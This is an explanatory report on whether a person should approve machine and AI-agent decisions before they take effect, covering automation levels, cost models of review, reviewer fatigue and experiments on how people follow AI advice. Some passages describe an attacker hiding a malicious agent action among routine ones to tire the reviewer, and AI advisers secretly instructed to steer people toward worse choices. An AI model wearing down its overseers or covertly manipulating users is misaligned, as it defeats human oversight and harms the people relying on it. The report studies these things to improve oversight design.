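# When machine decisions should take effect automatically and when a person should approve them first

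## What arrangements are possible between a machine's recommendation and its effect?

Software now recommends or makes many decisions that people used to make alone, such as which payment to block, which claim to refuse or how one aircraft should avoid another. Whoever runs such a system has to decide whether its output takes effect at once, after a delay in which someone can object, or only after a person approves it. Engineers have worked on this choice since at least the 1970s, mostly for cockpits, control rooms and remotely operated vehicles. It has come up again with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. A human check takes time and money, and it is worthwhile only if it changes some decisions.

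### One refund under five arrangements

Suppose an online shop uses software to handle complaints. A customer writes that a £60 kettle arrived broken. The software checks the customer's message and photograph against the order history and recommends a £60 refund. The arrangements below all start with this recommendation and differ only in the steps between it and the payment.

In an advice-only arrangement, the software shows its proposal on an employee's screen but cannot move any money. The employee can pay the £60, pay half of it, send a new kettle or refuse.

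Under ratification, a person must approve a specific machine decision before it takes effect. The software prepares the £60 payment but sends it only after the employee approves it. If she goes home without reviewing it, the software doesn't send the payment.

A veto window is a fixed period in which a person can stop a decision that otherwise takes effect automatically. For example, software might notify an employee at noon that it will send a customer a refund at five o'clock. If the employee never looks at the notice, the refund still goes out.

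Under automatic execution, the machine's decision takes effect without anyone approving it first. The shop's software can pay and then message the employee, or pay and only record the payment in a log. The message comes too late to stop the payment, but it may help the shop get the money back. With only the log, a mistake may go unnoticed until someone checks the log for another reason.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

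The best-known attempt to order these arrangements is a ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the seabed unaided, so the practical question was how much of each job to hand to a computer. The descriptions below follow the 1978 version, as reproduced in Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo's *Human control of AI systems* (2024). The refund column is an illustration.

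| Level | What the computer does | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has fully worked out | The employee decides and enters the amount |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | The screen lists refund, replacement and refusal |
| 3 | Also suggests one option, which the person need not follow | The list has "refund" highlighted |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take | The screen shows only "refund £60" |
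| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Ratification |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | Veto window |
| 7 | Does the whole job and reports what it did | Automatic execution with notice |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Automatic execution with a log |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to report | The software picks which payments the employee hears about |
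| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell anyone | The software also decides which complaints to act on |

Later authors reworded the scale. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998) words level 6 as allowing the person "a restricted time to veto", which may be only as long as the task allows, whereas "plenty of time" is long enough for the person to judge the case. The Patriot air-defence system, in its automatic mode, has given operators about fifteen seconds to veto a launch, and Patriot batteries have killed friendly aircrew whom the operators failed to recognise in that time. The short window was probably not the only cause. Tsamados and colleagues recount that the US Army also admitted to missing training standards, unclear procedures, and operators who commonly lost track of what was in the air. Level 6 covers both the Patriot's fifteen seconds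 and the shop's five hours, so the level is of little use unless the length of the window is also given.

Tsamados and colleagues also point out that the scale comes with no proper guidance on which level suits which setting, and they cite other researchers' complaints that it lacks empirical validation and ignores moral responsibility. The National Research Council warned against reading the levels as points on a measured dimension. It seems best to treat them as names for arrangements, and a higher number is neither better nor worse.

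### What changes between level 5 and level 6

At levels 5 and 6, the computer selects one action and the same person can prevent it. If that person doesn't respond, a level 5 proposal lapses or at least waits, while a level 6 proposal goes ahead. Engineers sometimes call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception".

Let *q* be the share of proposals that the employee looks at in time, and *d* the share of wrong refunds that she stops among those she looks at. Under ratification, the shop pays a wrong refund only if she looks and misses the error, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *d*). Under a veto window, the shop pays it unless she looks and catches the error, so the probability is 1 − *qd*. The probability is therefore higher under a veto window by 1 − *q*, the share of proposals she doesn't look at in time, regardless of how good she is at catching errors.

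If the machine proposes 1,000 refunds, 50 of them wrong, and the employee looks at 80% of both the wrong and the correct ones, she sees 40 wrong refunds. If *d* is 60%, she stops 24 of those and lets 16 through. She never sees the other 10, which are paid only under the veto window, so the shop pays 16 wrong refunds under ratification and 26 under the veto window. She also sees 760 of the 950 correct refunds and stops perhaps 15 by mistake (a correct decision that a reviewer stops is a false alarm). The 190 she doesn't see are still waiting under ratification but have been paid under the veto window. The shop therefore pays 10 more wrong refunds and 190 more correct ones under the veto window. Whether that is better overall depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which needs a separate calculation.

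If the employee clears her whole queue every day, *q* equals 1 and the same refunds are paid under both arrangements. Ratification may then be quicker, because a payment can go out as soon as she approves it, rather than waiting for the veto window to close.

All this assumes that she works the same way under both arrangements, and she may not. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a paper on teams of people and software agents, cites research in which performance improved most when the agent asked for consent before acting, compared with manual work and with a fully autonomous agent. The paper's explanation is that people who only override a machine are further from the decision and know less about what is going on, so they are less able to step in when they have to. If that is right, a veto window lowers *d* as well as letting unseen cases through. But the research compared asking for consent with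 full autonomy, so it is only indirect evidence about veto windows. Requiring approval could also make her less careful, because someone who must approve hundreds of payments a day may stop reading them.

### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number for a whole system hides a good deal. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers should split the work into four functions and choose a level of automation for each. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, goes through them with examples, mostly from aviation:

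- Information acquisition is the gathering of data, as a radar does. For the refund, it means collecting the message, the photograph and the order history.
- Information analysis turns the data into an estimate or a prediction, such as the point at which an aircraft should start its descent. Here it is the estimate that the kettle really did arrive broken.
- Decision selection picks an action. The software settles on £60 rather than a replacement.
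- Action implementation carries the action out, and the money moves.

A system can automate the second of these completely and the fourth not at all. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, comes close to this. It predicts a collision, selects a manoeuvre and calls out an instruction such as "climb", but it cannot fly the manoeuvre itself. The pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, though they may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong, which it occasionally is. Inagaki therefore places TCAS at level 4, although it leaves hardly any of the thinking to the pilots.

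The difference between advice and ratification can be small here. The National Research Council noted that an air traffic controller who accepts a computer's suggestion might speak the instruction to the pilot or send it over a data link with a single keystroke. The keystroke still counts as level 4, but in effort, and probably in attention, it is much closer to pressing "approve".

Automating the early stages also affects what a check at the end can catch. Some airliners hold back the fire bell during take-off until the aircraft has reached about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after the speed at which the crew commit to flying. A bell at the wrong moment could do harm, but holding it back means that a machine controls what the pilots know. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of how fair people find automation in judging, applies the same stages to court decisions. At the highest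 level of automation in the first stage, the computer gathers, filters and ranks the information without displaying any of it. A judge could sign every ruling produced that way and have nothing to compare it with. The signature would formally ratify the ruling but would probably change few outcomes. Whether the law would accept it as a human decision is a separate matter.

Designers seem to want different levels of automation at different stages. In *Designing by Degree*, experts on uncrewed naval vessels assessed three ways of dividing the work between crew and machine, and judged that the one with mixed levels best reflected operational, regulatory and technological realities. This is expert opinion about the designs, and the study did not measure how crews performed under them.

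### Four arrangements that people confuse with ratification

"Human in the loop" can describe several arrangements that protect against different things. You can tell them apart by who has to act to prevent harm and what happens if nobody does.

Under ratification, each decision takes effect only if a reviewer approves it, so nothing happens if she does not act. This protects people from harmful actions, such as a payment to a fraudster, but not from harmful delays. If an aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS) needed a supervisor's approval before it could call out "climb", the pilots would get no warning when the supervisor was absent.

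A hard limit is a bound set in advance that the system enforces and nobody can override at the moment of action. The shop might bar the software from paying any refund above £200. A person still has to choose the figure, but they do so beforehand, so the limit holds even when no staff are available. It stops only what the people who set it anticipated, so it would not stop a thousand fraudulent refunds of £60. If a manager can approve a £250 refund, £200 is a threshold for ratification rather than a hard limit.

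With monitoring and a stop button, a person watches the system run and can halt it. A veto window would show her each decision and how long she has to block it, but here the system carries on unless she notices a problem herself and presses the button. The National Research Council listed this task, watching for rare and unexpected events, among the known weaknesses of skilled air traffic controllers. Preventing one refund may also mean halting all of them, which gives her a reason to hesitate.

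Handover is the return of control from an automatic system to a person during operation. Inagaki distinguishes sharing control, where person and computer work on the same function together (a driver steers while a lane-keeping system adds a little torque), from trading it, where one has the function and then the other takes it. Handover is a form of trading, so the person receives the whole task, often at a difficult moment, rather than a proposal to accept or reject. The shop's software might stop halfway through an angry correspondence and pass it to the employee. If she does not pick it up, the outcome depends on the fallback the designers built. That fallback matters more in a moving car than for a complaint that can wait in a queue. More automation may make taking over harder. A meta-analysis cited in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* found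 that it improved routine performance but worsened people's performance when they had to take over after a failure.

An appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, and the person harmed usually has to start it. When software wrongly refuses a refund, the customer has to realise the mistake, find out where to complain and make the effort to do so. If the customer gives up, the refusal stands and the shop has no record of the mistake. Appeals also rarely correct errors that benefit the customer, since someone who receives £60 by mistake has little reason to report it.

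### Properties of the decision itself

The same arrangement can work well for one decision and badly for another. The National Research Council illustrated this with two air traffic control tasks. When a computer hands an aircraft from one controller to the next, the risk is low and the consequences are easy to predict. But a pilot who receives an instruction from a computer may misunderstand it or be unable to comply, so the Council wanted tasks with that kind of uncertainty kept at the lower levels of the scale.

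Uncertainty is hard to judge in the abstract, and the evidence from other fields concerns five more specific properties. Reversibility is how fully someone can undo the decision once it has taken effect, and how much money or effort that takes. The time available is how long the decision can wait after the machine's output before the delay does harm. The visibility of errors is the chance that a reviewer who looks at a wrong decision can tell from the screen that it is wrong. The number of linked decisions matters because one faulty rule can produce thousands of identical mistakes before anyone has reviewed the first. The fifth property is who bears the harm. A shop loses the money when its software pays a refund by mistake, but a wrongly refused refund harms a customer who had no say in how the shop arranged its checks.

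## How can one work out whether a human check is worth its cost?

Decision theory offers a standard way to compare acting at once with asking someone first. For each option, one lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability and adds up the results. The option with the highest total is the best on average. Most of the difficulty lies in finding realistic numbers, particularly for how often the person who checks is right.

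### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz (1999) applied this method to LookOut, an experimental Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. If the user didn't reply, it withdrew the question after a while and left the calendar unchanged, so asking was a form of ratification.

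Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. These values are illustrative:

| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Let *g* be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected utilities are then:

- Acting: 1 × *g* + 0 × (1 − *g*) = *g*
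- Doing nothing: 0.3*g* + 0.8(1 − *g*) = 0.8 − 0.5*g*
- Asking: 0.85*g* + 0.65(1 − *g*) = 0.65 + 0.2*g*

If the program could not ask, it should act whenever *g* is greater than 0.8 − 0.5*g*, or above about 0.53. If it can ask, asking is better than doing nothing when 0.65 + 0.2*g* is greater than 0.8 − 0.5*g*, which is when *g* is above about 0.21. Acting is better than asking when *g* is greater than 0.65 + 0.2*g*, or above about 0.81. So the program should ask when *g* is between these two values, act when it is higher, and do nothing when it is lower.

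These thresholds depend on the situation. If the user can close an unwanted calendar window with one click, that outcome might be worth 0.4 rather than 0. The program should then act without asking once the probability that the user wants the window reaches about 0.63. Horvitz also noted that an unwanted action is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting.

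DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use a simpler version for AI agents, with one cost for a mistake and another for asking a person. An agent should act alone only if its probability of being right is at least 1 minus the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%. They tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals, and found that the accuracy at which a model switched from asking to acting ranged from about 53% to over 90%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. The models also overestimated their accuracy in about two-thirds of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

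The researchers then trained one model to write out the cost calculation before deciding. It chose correctly almost every time when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but only about 84% of the time when the prompt didn't. So an agent can learn the rule fairly easily and still apply it badly because it lacks an accurate estimate of its own error rate.

### When the person's answer may be wrong

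The value Horvitz assigns to asking the user depends only on what the user really wants, so Horvitz in effect assumes that the user answers correctly. That assumption is reasonable when the question is about the user's own plans, but much less so when an employee has to judge whether a photograph of a broken kettle is genuine.

In both columns of the table, asking is worth 0.15 less than the right choice, so the interruption loses 0.15. Suppose that 20% of answers are wrong, whether or not the user wants the action. Asking is then worth 0.71 if the user wants the action and 0.49 if they don't, and it is the best option only when the probability that they want it is between about 0.43 and 0.63. If 30% of answers are wrong, asking is never the best option.

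In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It treats the person as fallible too, and assigns the job to whichever has the better expected value. The calculation uses how likely each is to miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, how often failures occur, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions.

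Whether a human check is worth its cost can depend on how often failures occur. Suppose a missed failure costs $1,000 and a false alarm costs $20. A machine misses 5% of failures and raises a false alarm in 3% of normal cases, while a person misses 20% and raises a false alarm in 1%. If 1% of cases are failures, the machine's errors cost $1.09 per case on average and the person's cost $2.20. If only 0.1% are failures, the machine's errors cost $0.65 and the person's cost $0.40, because the machine's extra false alarms now cost more than the person's extra misses.

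### An inequality for review

Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion is for choosing between a person and a machine, but under ratification the person checks what the machine has already decided. The inequality below combines the misses and false alarms in their criterion with Horvitz's choice between acting and asking. The inequality is this report's own and does not come from either paper.

Suppose a machine's proposed action is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong action that takes effect causes a loss *L*. Without review, the average loss is *pL* per action. A reviewer with detection rate *d* stops that share of the wrong actions, so review saves an average of *pdL* per action.

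Its costs have three parts. The reviewer's time costs *c*, and the delay costs *w*. The reviewer also blocks a share *f* of the correct actions, and each of these false alarms loses a benefit *B*. Review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Suppose an agent's actions are wrong 1% of the time, and each wrong action loses $10,000. Each review costs $5, plus $3 for the delay, and the reviewer blocks 2% of correct actions, at $200 each. The expected cost of review is therefore 5 + 3 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 200, or $11.96 per action. If the reviewer catches 60% of wrong actions, review prevents an average loss of $60 per action and is clearly worthwhile. At 10%, it prevents only $10, which is less than it costs. The break-even detection rate is about 12%, so the decision depends heavily on the reviewer's actual rate, which few operators will know unless they plant errors and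 count how many the reviewer catches.

Now suppose the operator can reverse a wrong action and recover 90% of the loss. *L* falls to $1,000, and a review that catches 60% of errors saves only $6, less than it costs. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $10. But the operator can reverse only the errors that someone notices, so the 90% must be an average over all errors, including those nobody notices.

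The same review can also stop being worth its cost if the machine improves. With *d* at 60% and the original loss of $10,000, review costs more than it saves once the error rate drops below about one in 500. For small losses, the limit is usually the reviewer's time. In the shop from the previous section, 5% of refunds were wrong and the employee caught 60% of the wrong ones she looked at, so her check saves an average of £1.80 on a £60 refund. If her time costs 30p a minute, a six-minute check uses up the whole saving, even before counting the correct refunds she refuses.

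The inequality also works for a veto window, but the saving, the review cost and the false alarms shrink in proportion to the share of actions that the reviewer looks at in time, while every action still has to wait. If she looks at a fifth of the agent's actions, the saving is $12 and the cost $4.79, so the window is worth its cost, though it gains far less than reviewing every action. When a delay of seconds matters, as in the cockpit situations that Inagaki modelled, the cost of waiting, *w*, can exceed all the other terms.

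### Why false alarms belong in the sum

A reviewer who blocks every action catches every error, but also blocks every correct action. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) includes this trade-off in a mathematical model in which a reviewer sees noisy evidence and rejects an action if the evidence of an error is strong enough. Better evidence lets her catch more errors with the same number of false alarms, but without it she can catch more only by accepting more false alarms.

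The table applies that model to the agent above, first with the reviewer who stops 60% of wrong actions and 2% of correct ones, then with the same reviewer being stricter on the same evidence.

| Wrong actions stopped | Correct actions blocked | Average gain from review, per action |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | $48 |
| 85% | 10% | $57 |
| 96% | 30% | $29 |
| 100% | 100% | −$106 |

Some extra strictness is worthwhile here because a missed error costs fifty times as much as a false alarm. Past a certain point, though, the added false alarms cost more than the extra errors caught would have. A detection rate is therefore of little use in judging whether a check is worth having unless the false-alarm rate is reported too.

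### A reviewer who tires

So far *d* has been a fixed number. If a reviewer tires or stops reading closely, *d* depends on how many requests she has already handled, so each request changes *d* for the ones after it.

Turan (2026) simulated this for a coding agent in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan put together 125 actions the agent might propose, from installing a package to disguised commands that delete files, and labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should be blocked. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly. Its chance of judging correctly then fell by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%.

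When all 125 actions went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones (about 47) took effect. The best setting sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones (about 35) take effect, including those the reviewer never saw. Sending fewer requests helped because harmless ones no longer wore the reviewer out before a dangerous one arrived. The pattern was the same at other capacities. For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 did best with 72% of actions, letting 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action went to review.

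Turan also calculated the best policy assuming the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Letting through an action that should be blocked counted as 50 times as bad as a needless request, and the best policy was to send the reviewer almost everything. Allowing *d* to fall changed this conclusion completely.

An attacker can exploit the same effect. In another simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. A cautious guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review tired the reviewer so much that the attack succeeded 40% of the time. With a guard that sent 26%, the attack always failed after 50 routine actions and only began to succeed after about 100.

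These results come from a simulation, not from measurements of real people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from it. The labels are Turan's own judgments, and other judges might well disagree. Three versions of a language model, told to review the 125 actions as cautious, pragmatic or compliance-minded people, agreed only moderately with one another, and their majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time. The simulation shows that extra review can let more harm through, but the 64% figure is no guide to configuring a real system.

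Some evidence suggests that reviewers' performance changes over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. In the inequality, *f* therefore rose from about 17% to 28%, but we can't tell from these figures how *d* changed. Tiredness may cost money through needless alarms as well as missed errors.

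The simple inequality leaves out the cost of a falling detection rate. In the worked example, each percentage point of *d* is worth $1 per reviewed action. If an extra request lowers *d* by two points for each of the next 25 reviews, it costs $50 in addition to its own $11.96. The total of $61.96 is slightly more than the $60 the request saves, so a request that seemed well worth making produces a small net loss.

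### Learning to defer under limited capacity

Turan took the idea of a reviewer who tires from research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns from past cases which decisions to make itself and which to pass to a person. Mou and colleagues trace the field to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that could decline to answer when unsure and pass the case on. In 2018, Madras and colleagues objected that deferring whenever the classifier is unsure ignores how well the person performs, as Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) recount in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. In the standard version since then, the system defers only if the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right.

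Choosing cases in this way can beat both full automation and full human review. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues studied photographs of the retina that doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm alone about 4%, but dividing the images between them reduced it to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, which left time for several doctors to look at each of the harder ones.

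The same applies to the inequality, because an average *p* can hide large differences between actions. Suppose half of the agent's actions are wrong 0.05% of the time and the other half 1.95%, so the average is still 1%. Reviewing only the riskier half keeps $58,500 of the $60,000 that full review saves per thousand actions, at half the cost.

Reviewers also have limited hours. Without a limit on workload, a system that looks for the best decision-maker may send every case to the same analyst. Alves and colleagues built a method that limits how many cases each analyst gets and accounts for the different costs of missed fraud and false alarms. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods, though the nine fraud analysts in the tests were simulated.

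*w* also varies with the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for a language model that can pass questions to a busy group of experts. The model should defer if the expected cost of its own error exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra future cost of making the queue longer. So it may refer a doubtful answer to the experts when the queue is short but give the same answer directly when the queue is long. The rule covers waiting in much more detail than the inequality above, but it has no *d* or *f* because the paper assumes that the experts are always right.

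Their work also shows that a review has value as a measurement. When the model answers a question itself, nobody checks the answer, and the system never learns whether it was wrong. An operator who stops all review because *p* is low will therefore have trouble noticing when *p* rises. Their algorithm starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and defers more often until it has collected enough expert answers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a similar problem on social platforms, where a backlog of posts also delays the human verdicts the algorithm learns from.

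Two recent methods account for experts getting tired. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) assume that a person's performance improves briefly as they warm up and then declines with each case. Their system learns to give the person the cases where their help matters most. In tests with simulated people, it was more accurate than earlier methods. Mou and colleagues track whether the expert's recent answers were right. In simulations based on the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled pictures, their system was about 1 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the people's actual answers, although for one person the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

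It also matters whether the reviewer can do anything about an error she finds. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ranked 720 answers, half of them wrong, for a reviewer who could check only a fifth. Ranking by risk alone found almost as many wrong answers as ranking by risk, severity and fixability together. But about 43 of the errors it found could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 for the combined ranking. The combined ranking also left more of the serious errors unchecked. That drawback probably matters more for ratification, because a reviewer can block a payment without knowing how to correct it.

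A more general difficulty in applying this research to ratification is that a reviewer sees the machine's proposal first, whereas in learning to defer the person usually decides the case afresh. The reviewer may accept the proposal because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A person who gets 90% of cases right when working alone may therefore catch far fewer than 90% of the machine's mistakes.

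### Losses that don't fit the inequality

For rare disasters, *p* is nearly impossible to estimate. If an agent has made 10,000 payments without a disaster, that record is still compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a disaster rate of up to about one in 3,300. If a disaster would cost $100 million, the expected loss per payment could be anything from almost nothing to $30,000, so the inequality can justify reviewing every payment or none. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt the operator, because the operator wouldn't survive to benefit from the savings on all the other payments. A hard limit on payment size doesn't require an estimate of *p*.

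The inequality also treats each error as a separate event. If one faulty rule produces a thousand wrong refunds, the first one the employee catches may reveal the rest, so catching it is worth far more than £60. Checking a small sample of refunds may then be enough. At a detection rate of 60%, an employee who checks five of the faulty refunds has a 99% chance of catching at least one, provided her misses are independent. If all five rely on the same forged photograph, and she either catches them all or misses them all, the chance is still only 60%. Her errors can also be correlated with the machine's, because both rely on the same order history and photographs. The relevant *d* is therefore her detection rate on the mistakes this machine makes, which may be lower than her rate on mistakes in general.

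Errors can also spread from one action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple cost model in which the harm from an unreviewed action grows with the share of other actions that nobody reviews. Without spreading, the best policy is to review everything if the harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise. With spreading, reviewing some actions can be best even when each one does little harm. In one example, the harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. That fraction depends on an assumed rate of spreading, and the model has no term for errors that the reviewer misses.

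Finally, *L* depends on whose losses count. When software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the agency that runs it saves money, at least at first. If the agency counts only its own budget, *L* is zero or negative and review is never worth its cost. The agency could count the claimant's loss instead, but someone has to put a price on a month without rent money, or on the chance to be heard before an official decides. That is partly a moral judgment, and the people who would bear the loss may reasonably object to the agency making it for them. A legislature can also give people a right to a human decision even where review costs more than it saves. The agency can then use the inequality to organise the reviews, but not to justify dropping them.

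## How often do people catch a machine's mistake when asked to approve?

The worked examples in the previous section mostly assumed that a reviewer stops 60% of wrong decisions. Measured detection rates in visual search vary widely. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people looking for a target in laboratory images have missed as few as 7% of targets, while airport baggage screeners have missed as many as 95%. Neither figure comes from people approving a machine's proposals, so the detection rate for that task has to be estimated from experiments on the separate things that can go wrong.

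### Accepting what the machine proposes

A reviewer with automation bias still looks at the proposal, whereas a complacent one hardly does, because the machine has usually been right before.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues that measured how far bad advice can move people. The 233 participants faced everyday financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to handle criticism at work. Each choice had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral, some had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and some had both that instruction and a set of established persuasion techniques. The two misleading kinds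 raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in the financial choices and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial choices, 87% and 79% of participants still called the misleading advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

Asking reviewers whether they find a machine helpful is therefore a poor way to learn how often it misleads them. But the advice in this experiment was meant to mislead, and ordinary software errors don't come with arguments for accepting them, so the experiment may overstate how readily people accept such errors.

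Expertise seems to help somewhat. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and they finished less of the test.

People also override machines that are right. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) discusses a study of radiologists who received predictions from an AI tool that performed better than two-thirds of them. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance, partly because they often overrode the tool when it was confident. Many of those overrides presumably rejected correct predictions.

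### Rare errors

A reviewer who checks a good machine sees few errors, which makes each one harder to catch. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too, and drivers overlook road hazards more often when hazards are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Many real checks look for targets rarer than 1%. In North America, for example, screening finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

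Because of this effect, the value of review falls faster than the error rate as a machine improves. In the previous section's inequality, review saves *p* × *d* × *L* per action. Suppose the error rate *p* falls fiftyfold, from 50% to 1%. If the detection rate *d* also falls from 93% to 70%, as in Wolfe's task, the saving falls about 66-fold.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. The earlier explanation is that people learn that "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, so they start to demand stronger evidence before giving any other. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that searchers disengage more often when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions another explanation, that people respond "absent" too quickly out of motor habit.

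An operator would want to know which of these is the cause. If a reviewer is demanding too much evidence, stricter instructions should get her to stop more wrong decisions, but also to raise more false alarms. They probably won't do much if she isn't paying attention.

### Too little time and nothing to look at

Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum on how the insurer Cigna met this requirement. A program called PXDX checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for refusal. Former employees said that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

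Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, and one doctor refused 121,000 of them. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total.

More time would not have helped the doctors much, because they had almost nothing to examine. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read van Terheyden's medical record and decided the test was justified.

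The expense of fully reviewing claims had also protected some patients. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna had paid many small claims instead. Batch approval removed that expense, though a doctor still signed the refusals. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If each claim had needed a full review, most of those refusals would probably have cost more than they saved, and Cigna would have paid the claims.

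Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payments, that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, and that the reviews happen after the patient has received care.

The share of wrong refusals is unknown. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. In a later report on a congressional inquiry, ProPublica said that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. The 80% figure isn't an error rate for PXDX, because it concerns another process and people tend to appeal when they expect to win.

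Cigna designed its process for speed, but a long queue can also weaken a check unintentionally. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that users sometimes stop paying attention to an agent's repeated requests for approval, much as Turan assumed in the simulation of a tiring reviewer.

### A trial with the agent's opinions set by coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with a randomised trial in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

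Fifty analysts experienced in causal inference (working out from data what effect something had) spent about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code. They had to estimate how far an advisory programme had raised productivity at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend extending the programme to every farm or ending it. Along the way they made four choices about method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the final recommendation:

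| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in level between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Only those enrolled |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |

In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts made a series of choices between two defensible options. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

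The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, but they would have matched it 50% of the time by chance. A better measure is how much the agent's preference changed their choices. If 86% pick an option when the agent favours it and 14% pick it when the agent favours the other, the agent's preference moved the choice by 72 percentage points, which is the effect the paper reports.

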